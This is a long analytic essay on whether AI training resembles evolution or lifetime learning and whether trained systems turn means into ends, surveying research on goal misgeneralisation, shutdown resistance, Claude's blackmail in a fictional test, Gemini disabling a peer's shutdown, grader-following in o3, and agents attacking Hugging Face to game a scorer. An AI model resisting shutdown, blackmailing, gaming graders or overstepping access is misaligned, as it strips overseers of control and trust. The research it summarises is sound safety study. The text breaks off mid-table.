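Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops. Evolution, the outer loop, takes one step per generation, and learning, the inner loop, runs throughout each life. Like learning, AI training adjusts connection strengths in response to experience, but it usually starts from random weights, whereas a newborn brain already has a great deal of structure. Zador concludes that training has to accomplish what both loops do in animals, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

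Forecasts about AI depend on whether one compares training to evolution (the outer loop) or to learning within a lifetime (the inner loop). If training is like evolution, we should expect the outcome that worries Soares, a capable system that cares little about the criterion that shaped it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, prefers the inner loop. He likens the genome to the code that developers write, learning within a lifetime to a training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the behaviour of a trained system. Evolution then corresponds at most to the developers' search for good settings across many runs.

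Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, takes a similar view but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Pope objects to the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in the city, because nobody alive today was trained on the savannah. A child who grew up foraging learned what to eat when sweet foods were fruit and honey, while a child today learns it among soft drinks. These are separate training runs with similar reward circuits and different data. The difference between the resulting adults is therefore weak evidence of how one trained system behaves when its conditions change.

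According to one published reply to Pope, this offers little reassurance. If each person is a new training run, then a person's values depend on her particular data, rewards and circumstances, and AI developers change all three from one model to the next.

Whether gradient descent is compared with evolution or with lifetime learning also changes what the human sweet tooth illustrates. In the comparison with evolution, someone who enjoys a diet drink illustrates inner misalignment, because she has learned a goal, sweetness, that differs from the criterion that shaped her. In the comparison with lifetime learning, sweetness is the reward, and she wants exactly what her reward circuits reinforce. The fault then lies in the reward, which no longer tracks nutrition. This is closer to reward hacking, and developers would address it differently, by writing a better reward or revising it when conditions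 change, neither of which natural selection could do quickly.

But lifetime learning also produces mismatches between what is rewarded and what the learner wants. Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, even though it would strongly activate his reward circuits. People come to value particular friends, projects and principles, and many avoid things that would give them more reward. So even if AI training resembles lifetime learning, a trained system might not want its reward, and what it does want would depend on the order and setting in which it received rewards.

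Byrnes imagines a demigod, Ev, to show what a designer should expect. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning brain and inborn drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, tests the design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, many people still eat when they are hungry and care for their children. But they also explore virtual worlds, organise their lives around astrology, and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

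Ev chose every drive and the entire learning procedure, and the results still surprised her. According to Byrnes, people have drifted over the centuries towards things that satisfy their drives more directly, such as ice cream and video games. The strongest human values have drifted less. They come from social drives and still mostly concern other people, perhaps because no technology has yet satisfied those drives as easily as sugar satisfies taste. Byrnes thinks artificial companions might do so.

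Ev is a less extreme case than natural selection because she had a purpose. But she left her creations alone for 100,000 years, which is far more careless than an AI developer needs to be. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about these arguments, one speaker objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That is a fair answer to the claim that training cannot shape goals at all, but the argument over Ev is about what happens once a system can do things that its training never included.

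### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities will at some point grow suddenly across many fields and its good behaviour will not keep up.

Soares bases the first claim on human history. Humans reached the Moon even though no one had bred them for rocketry. Animals improved slowly on measures such as air speed, altitude and cargo capacity for hundreds of millions of years, until one species far surpassed all others within a few centuries. Soares thinks general intelligence beyond some level would be enough for an AI system to make a similar leap, even if it couldn't rewrite its own code, since humans can't redesign their brains either.

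Soares illustrates the second claim with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds. The system answers moral questions well and learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which its makers take as evidence that it will accept being shut down. When its abilities then increase sharply, its reasoning skill carries over to the new conditions, but its habit of accepting shutdown now interferes with its other goals, and he expects it to lose that habit.

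This is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because he predicted them. He admits that most of the early evidence he expects is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, though he can't specify the thresholds.

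### Did culture release a hidden reserve?

Pope accepts that human abilities increased sharply, but offers an explanation that would not apply to AI. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the generation dies. Only the genes carry over, and they change very little. Humans preserved more of what they learned by teaching their children.

If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than the genes do. On this account, the change came from culture preserving some of what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost with each generation, rather than from brains suddenly becoming much better at learning.

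AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result. To work as evolution does, they would have to train a system through billions of steps, delete it, and make one small adjustment to the code before starting again. Developers do often train new models from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computing power than the last that they lose little by starting over. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, the computing power used for all the earlier models combined would equal only about 11% of that used for the newest one.

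Pope also points to experiments with nested training. One method used 10 to 40 times as much compute on the inner learner as on the outer process, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner part. He argues that repeating the human case would require a developer to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more compute than the outer process, and let it run without supervision, which he thinks nobody sensible would do.

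Pope describes two other ways abilities could still grow quickly: AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to allow experiments along the way.

### What is known about culture

Pope's argument depends on our understanding why human abilities took off, and critics deny that we do. Animals passed on what they learned long before humans did. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and mothers influence their offspring through hormones. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggests considerable capacity for imitation. If any species could have gained easily by passing on more, it is strange that evolution left that gain unused for so long.

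Perhaps, then, our ancestors lacked something other than the capacity to transmit. Culture may have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, vary and compete, and which led to fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. One critic imagines a 128-bit spell that gives a 50% fitness advantage to any ancestor who repeats it exactly. A species could have had ample means of passing on the spell but not have found it. If human history was like this, the take-off depended on finding something by chance, and the same might happen with AI.

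Looking at children today can't settle the matter either. They absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but they descend from thousands of generations that had already adapted to living with culture. Their talent for learning from others may therefore be a result of the take-off rather than its cause.

One reader defended Pope by saying that these other channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver's dam helps its offspring without teaching them to build a better one, and imitation passes on how to do something but not why it works. That seems right, and it preserves much of Pope's account. Before culture, learning may have passed between generations without improving much. But several other explanations remain plausible, so Pope's account can't support his conclusion that human evolution provides no evidence at all about how suddenly AI will advance.

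That conclusion fails for another reason. If human abilities had risen gradually over millions of years, people would rightly have cited this as evidence against a sudden jump in AI. The sudden rise must therefore be at least slight evidence for one, by the same arithmetic that applied to Garfinkel's argument.

Byrnes finds a different gap. Scientific progress requires people to do three things: generate ideas and pass them on, select the good ones, and build on them. Pope's account deals mainly with the first. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Early in 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models could not yet do all three to any significant degree, though he warned that his judgement might be out of date within hours. A system that could do all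 three would keep discovering new options. Like humans, it would cause its own distribution shift, which would continue for as long as it kept learning.

In reply, optimists including Pope say that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. A person with no idea how to engineer a plague can still be firmly against engineering one. If training gives an AI system preferences like these, they can still guide it after its abilities have grown far beyond their present level, and it can ask when it is unsure.

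Byrnes accepts that this works if the preferences are robust, or if people check each discovery as it comes. He doubts whether they will. A company that wants an AI chief executive wants one that makes discoveries in new fields, and nobody can test beforehand how it will react to them. He adds that he has watched people all his life and can observe his own mind from the inside, yet still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

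Pope's objection therefore applies mostly to the first of Soares's two claims. If Pope is right, abilities will grow more smoothly than they did in humans, and developers will have more chances to notice and correct faults. But goals could still fail to carry over to new conditions, even if those conditions arrive gradually. For example, people like refined sugar even though it became available over centuries.

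### Which differences affect goals?

The table's last column shows how each difference affects the chance that an AI system's goals diverge from what its developers intended, compared with the human case.

| Difference | Natural selection | AI training | Divergent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The weights themselves | Less likely |
| Room for detail | A genome far too small to list the brain's connections | A separate adjustment for every weight | Less likely, if the system has the right concept |
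| How each change arises | Random mutation, then selection | A calculated gradient | Neither, where Whitelam and colleagues' result applies |
| Frequency of feedback | Once per life | Every word in pretraining, often once per response in reinforcement learning | Less likely, except where a wrong cue regularly accompanies reward |
| What earns success | Actual descendants | A formula or a judge's opinion, which appearances can satisfy | More likely |
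| Correction | Nobody checks or starts again | Developers can test, alter and retrain | Less likely, if they can detect the fault |
| Keeping what was learned | Mostly lost at death until culture | Developers can copy it in full | Neither (it affects how fast abilities grow) |

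## Do trained AI systems turn means into ends?

A model may dodge a shutdown or cheat on a test for several reasons, only one of which is that it has developed a drive of its own. Most experiments on this question observed only the behaviour, which isn't enough to tell these reasons apart. To find out whether a means has become an end, experimenters have to make it useless and see whether the model still pursues it.

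### The persistence test

A means has become an end if the system still pursues it when it no longer serves the task. By this standard, sweetness has become an end for humans.

The same behaviour can have two other causes. The system may work out afresh from its current situation that the means would help, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does when it concludes that it should stay switched on. Or it may misread its instructions, for example by mistaking a shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by changing the situation.

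| Situation | Staying on has become an end | Staying on is a means worked out afresh | The instructions are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, vague instructions | Resists | Resists | Sometimes resists |
| Task unfinished, clear order to put shutdown first | Resists, if the want is strong | Complies, if orders outrank the task | Complies |
| Task finished, then an order to shut down | Resists, if the want is strong | Complies | Complies |

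The last situation is the most informative, though even there a weak want could stay hidden behind a stronger habit of obeying orders.

The system must also be able to detect that the means has stopped helping. Experimenters normally freeze a network's weights before they test it, so a small game-playing network can't unlearn anything during the test. If it keeps pursuing the means, that shows what it learned in training, but more training might have removed the behavior. A language model can read that circumstances have changed and act differently with the same weights, so if it still pursues the means, that is stronger evidence that the means has become an end.

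### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the best-known early experiments. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in every training level it was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

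An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents probably never valued the coin, even though running right had been the way to reach it and so looks like a means that became an end. Each agent had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. This resembles human evolution more closely than the phrase "turning means into ends" implies, because our ancestors did not start out wanting fitness and later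 come to prefer sugar.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable to test which goal the agents had learned. The critic gave its highest value estimates to positions just in front of the wall, but the agents ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. It would be hard to identify a single learned goal for such a system without specifying which component controls its behaviour.

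The key-collecting agent is a clearer case, because keys really were a means of opening boxes. When there were twice as many keys as boxes, the agent made a detour to gather every key before opening the last box, although half the keys were useless and this delayed its reward. Sometimes it was distracted by the display of keys it had already collected and spent the rest of the game trying to collect those. The agent's pursuit of keys passes the persistence test, with the reservation that its weights were frozen.

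Both failures depended on what the training levels left out. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. An agent that simply runs right picks up over half of randomly placed coins by accident, so it would have lost its reward in only about

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.555) \approx 0.9\%$$

of those levels. That was enough for training to favour the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere at all.

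### Goals that go along with reward

Ngo and colleagues propose as a general rule that, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. They give three reasons why undesirable goals might be consistently correlated with reward.

First, the reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If human judges often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, training will strengthen whatever makes a model convincing rather than truthful. Second, some goals concern how the reward is delivered, such as maximising the number that a supervisor records. Such a goal correlates with reward whatever the reward is supposed to measure. Third, some things accompany success by accident or because they are widely useful. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly strengthen the pursuit of resources until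 a system seeks them even when it doesn't need them. Ngo and colleagues compare this with the human desire for social approval, which correlated with fitness among our ancestors.

The third reason is the closest to the evolutionary idea, but instead of evolution it requires only a score, a means that regularly precedes the score, and a process that strengthens whatever came before a high score.

However, correlation with reward can't fully explain which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end of the level predicted reward equally well, so correlation did not favour either. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had been equally reliable in training, but the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

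Another maze experiment gives more reason to doubt the rule. The agent's reward was a piece of cheese, which at first always lay in the top right corner. The researchers then scattered the cheese over a growing region around that corner, so that only the cheese still predicted reward perfectly. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. It had learned a goal that was easier to learn instead of one that was better correlated with reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the network can represent the stand-in more simply, or when the stand-in gives feedback more often, as picking up keys does compared with opening boxes.

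Ngo and colleagues note, however, that a system that schemes, in Carlsmith's sense, could earn high reward while pursuing almost any long-term goal, because high reward makes developers more likely to deploy it and less likely to change it. A huge range of goals would then be consistently correlated with reward, so the rule would no longer narrow down which goals to expect.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes language models favour generally useful means. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and others, in which larger models and models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. They also cite a 2023 study by Pan and others, in which models trained to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. But a model's stated desires may not match its conduct,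 and a model can seek power in a game only because it brings points. To show that power had become an end, the experimenters would have had to test whether the models still sought it when it no longer helped them score.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes an experiment that tested whether AI models would let a script switch them off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran it at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

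The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, so this result alone is consistent with the models working out on the spot that resisting shutdown would help them do so. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% after the researchers specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the position of its instructions as well as their wording, which may explain the discrepancy.

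Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, then built a similar environment to find out why models resisted. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied over 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately run the command, such as trying to hand in answers early.

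| Version of the experiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace the wiped one | 100% |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The last version is the persistence test. Once the model had handed in its answers, staying on could no longer help with them, and it never resisted. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, but if it were above about 0.3%, a run of 1,000 without a failure would be unlikely:

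$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

For the other two models the corresponding limit is about 0.6%.

Gemini's written reasoning also supports the idea that it misread the situation. In 89% of the runs where it had received the advance instruction and still failed to comply, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

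The models could still have a mild preference for staying on that their obedience outweighs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say only that the environment is too confusing to measure such a preference. They also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, even in their environment. The result therefore depends heavily on the exact wording, which is a problem for anyone relying on a prompt to control a system. But this sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive.

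Thorstad gives three more reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. The task involved no harm, let alone a catastrophe. The evidence also comes from a single kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one critic objected that it hardly matters whether survival is an end. If a model concludes in every new session that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its work, it will resist each time without having any lasting goal. This is the instrumental convergence argument, and the experiments don't refute it. One of the researchers replied that the difference matters a great deal, because developers could control such a model by telling it which instructions come first. A model with its own goal that persists across settings might ignore those instructions.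 They disagree about whether written priorities will keep working as systems become more capable, which a test on easy maths problems can't settle.

The same experiments raise a less familiar possibility, that finishing the task had itself become an end. The maths problems mattered to the user only as long as she wanted the answers. In most runs, Grok 4 kept solving them even though the prompt had told it to stop when the shutdown came. If it understood the instruction, it was pursuing the task after the task had stopped serving the user. Reinforcement learning gives an obvious reason for a means to become an end in this way, because it rewards completed tasks. But Grok 4 may also have mistaken the situation for a puzzle, so the experimenters would need to run this test in a setting that doesn't look like a game.

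### Resistance when no task requires it

Some findings are harder to explain as task pursuit. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, a model could infer from fictional company emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Thorstad recounts that Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

A reader of the DeepMind post pointed to a variant that comes close to a persistence test. Anthropic removed the explicit goal and told the models that their replacement would have exactly the same aims. Avoiding replacement should then have done little to further those aims, yet most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted that the new model shared their priorities, or reasoned that they had served the company well and so their removal must harm it. Others simply made statements such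 as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected a combination of a wish for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. If a model still thought that avoiding replacement was useful, its blackmail doesn't show that it valued self-preservation as an end.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz that tested whether models would protect other models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who worked on the peer experiments, told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the goal's importance.

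It is hard to see how a peer's survival could have been a means to another goal. Training may have rewarded cooperation in general, and the model may have extended that cooperation to other models. Alternatively, the model may have imitated the loyalty people show in human writing. Neither explanation requires the model to value its own survival.

### Do models seek reward for its own sake?

A system could also come to pursue the reward signal, or the approval of whatever assigns it. This is difficult to detect because a model that does good work to satisfy its grader (the program that scores its answers) behaves like one that does good work because the user wants it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

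The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, office memos and training manuals, and trained models further on them. In one version, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of computer code and users who preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy an example. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ after learning that the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, the measure is

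$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A large positive value means the model follows the grader. Earlier attempts changed beliefs about only one party and failed because the models inferred that everyone else must want the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each time. A model that others had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more than the original did, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that a second cheating model changed much less, which matched its makers' view that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

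The team then tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Their tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training. When the researchers set other parties against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

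Honesty tests showed the same trend. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when false documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without false documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded only finished tasks.

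These results are stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning because they show that beliefs about the grader caused the behaviour. But they come from unfinished versions of one model on a limited range of tasks, and the false documents may have affected the models in ways the researchers did not foresee. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a way to avoid being changed.

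To apply the persistence test, experimenters would have to convince a model that the grader could no longer affect it, and then see whether the model still tried to please the grader. A model that wanted approval as an end should continue, while one that was protecting some other aim would have no reason to. But convincing the model could be very difficult. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that late versions of o3 often followed a stray hint about which kind of number would earn reward, even though they had been plainly instructed to give another kind. They did so when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not a "cost" or "loss". Some continued after a warning that humans would review their reasoning, having convinced themselves that the warning was a bluff.

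One reader thought such crude cheating suggested that the model pursued reward for its own sake, since a model with a secret plan would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that such cheating does a model little harm, because companies release models that cheat anyway. A model might also have learned to pursue reward from a habit that once served a longer-term aim, without considering that aim each time. The habit would then be a stored conclusion, much like a taste for sugar. OpenAI has likewise written that it may be hard to classify a model's reasoning about oversight as serving an end or a means.

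Other work suggests that the meaning a model attaches to its reward affects what it learns. According to Højmark and colleagues, studies including Anthropic's 2025 *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* found that rewarding models for open cheating during training makes them misbehave in unrelated situations too. Telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable reduces this effect. The model can then earn reward for the same cheat but learn something different from it. A theory based only on which behaviour earned reward would not account for this difference, and neither would a comparison with natural selection, which has no equivalent to such an instruction.

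### The Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

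This is evidence that the agents were pursuing the score rather than the work it was supposed to measure. An agent that cared only about doing the task as intended could have reported that the task was impossible. But the finding does not show whether training had given the agents a lasting drive towards high scores. The test defined success as a pass from the scorer, so the agents could have adopted that goal from their instructions and then pursued it with great persistence. METR also had to analyse much of the enormous record using AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

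These agents seem to have valued survival in the test only for what it could contribute to a score, not as an end in itself. One had plenty of its budget left when others asked it to end its run early for an experiment that would help the group. It hesitated, then agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned an experiment because it might spoil its chance of passing.

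Yet the agents helped one another more than the pursuit of their own scores would explain. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the agents were often eager to help their peers even when this didn't help with their own tasks. They may have adopted the group's success as part of the goal, or training may have rewarded teamwork.

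We can't tell from the final behaviour which of these it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. If agents trained without those runs behaved differently when given the same instructions, that would be evidence of a learned tendency. Investigators would still need a persistence test to show that the original agents wanted the score for its own sake.

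### What evolution predicted and what reward explains

The game-playing agents are the best evidence for the evolutionary account, but a simpler account also explains their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans, as other writers had done as early as 2016, and the game with keys was proposed in 2019, before anyone published a result. These were real predictions, and they came true. In the simpler account, training rewards behaviour only in the situations that arise during training, and the network learns whichever successful rule is easiest. This also explains why a medical program learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for pneumonia, though nobody would say the program had desires. It also suggests the remedy, which was to vary the position of the coin.

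The comparison with humans gives the wrong prediction about reward-seeking. If AI systems resembled humans who ignore fitness, they would ignore their scores, but the o3 versions paid more attention to the grader as training continued. One possible reply is that our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness, whereas language models are trained on text about graders. But the evolutionary account is then compatible with either outcome. Højmark and colleagues argue more directly that working out what the grader rewards succeeds in many different training tasks, so more training should strengthen it.

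If useful means become ends, we would also expect some models to resist shutdown after their work is done. None did in the 2,000 runs that tested this. This result supports Zador and LeCun, but resistance to shutdown during a task counts against their further claim that AI systems without a survival instinct would be safe.

Neither account readily explains the behaviour that served no task and had no obvious link to reward, such as blackmail without an assigned goal and the protection of other models. The models may have learned both from the many stories in their training data, where people blackmail and protect others.

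## Do language models pick up human drives from text?

To predict human writing, a network has to predict what frightened, ambitious and loving people do. In a story about a shipwreck, for example, it will predict the next sentence better if it gives a higher probability to a sailor grabbing a plank than to him letting it drift past, so gradient descent strengthens weights that represent his wish to live. The network's score doesn't depend on whether the network itself keeps running. Natural selection gave people and other animals a fear of death, but the network learned the pattern from what people wrote about that fear.

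A language model that can portray a frightened sailor doesn't necessarily act frightened. Whether it does depends on how the characters it has learned affect its behavior as an assistant.

### From many characters to one assistant

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out a theory of how language models might pick up human drives from text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits the idea to earlier writers and describes two steps.

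During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate a huge cast of characters, or personas, including real and fictional people and AI systems. One example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, the model must track what each character wants and knows.

In the second step, called post-training, developers turn one of these characters into a product. They format the user's request as a line of dialogue, and the model writes the next line for a character called the Assistant. Further training makes this character more helpful and accurate. The user is then talking to something like a character in a story, and the beliefs and goals belong to that character, whether or not the network that writes its lines has any of its own.

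On this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a 95% chance that the Assistant means well and a 5% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant would slip a security hole into a user's program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of the Assistant doing this, the probability of malice is

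$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%$$

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would have written it, and the figure would have stayed at 5%.

Experiments have found this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm humans, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The same reasoning would explain why telling a model that a cheat is acceptable limits the damage from rewarding the cheat. Still, Marks and colleagues think that treating training as only this kind of updating goes too far.

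### Paperclips and navy blazers

Some of the behavioural evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Training that rewards good results should discourage such panic, but a model that predicts how a person would react might well produce it.

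In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and stopped just before it named a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips". Claude's post-training seems very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but paperclips are the stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks, where researchers look for patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to concepts. One team studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. They found a feature they could use to strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour, and it was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. A second team found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The pattern already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional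 humans. Post-training does add some new features, but in one comparison they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may detect reused features more easily than new ones, which would make their theory look better supported than it is.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one extreme view, the network is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to a character it simulates. On the other, the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals.

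An intermediate possibility is that the network learns a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob on that subject and as Alice on most others. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies, and testing either character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

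One experiment counts against the idea that a language model is a purely neutral simulator. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. Although the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version without post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

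Reinforcement learning can also produce skilled goal-seeking that involves no characters, as it did in programs that mastered chess and Go without human examples. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much heavier post-training will make goals that belong to no persona more likely. They did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they did not measure its usefulness.

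### Agents that could starve

If language models learn human drives from text, these drives should appear when a model has something to lose. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food.

The agents' world was a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A language model controlled each agent, choosing its actions and writing short notes to itself. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 from a patch of food. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take what it had. The prompt included these rules, and the rule that an agent without energy would die, but no goal.

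In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami let GPT-4o-mini agents reproduce but not share or attack. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers suggest that this reflects an intrinsic reproductive drive. But the prompt listed reproduction as one of a handful of actions, and they report no comparison with agents that chose among those actions at random.

The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. Killing the other agent would roughly double the survivor's remaining time. The researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. They report percentages, but these and their standard deviations are consistent with six runs per condition, so the table shows counts out of six.

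| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
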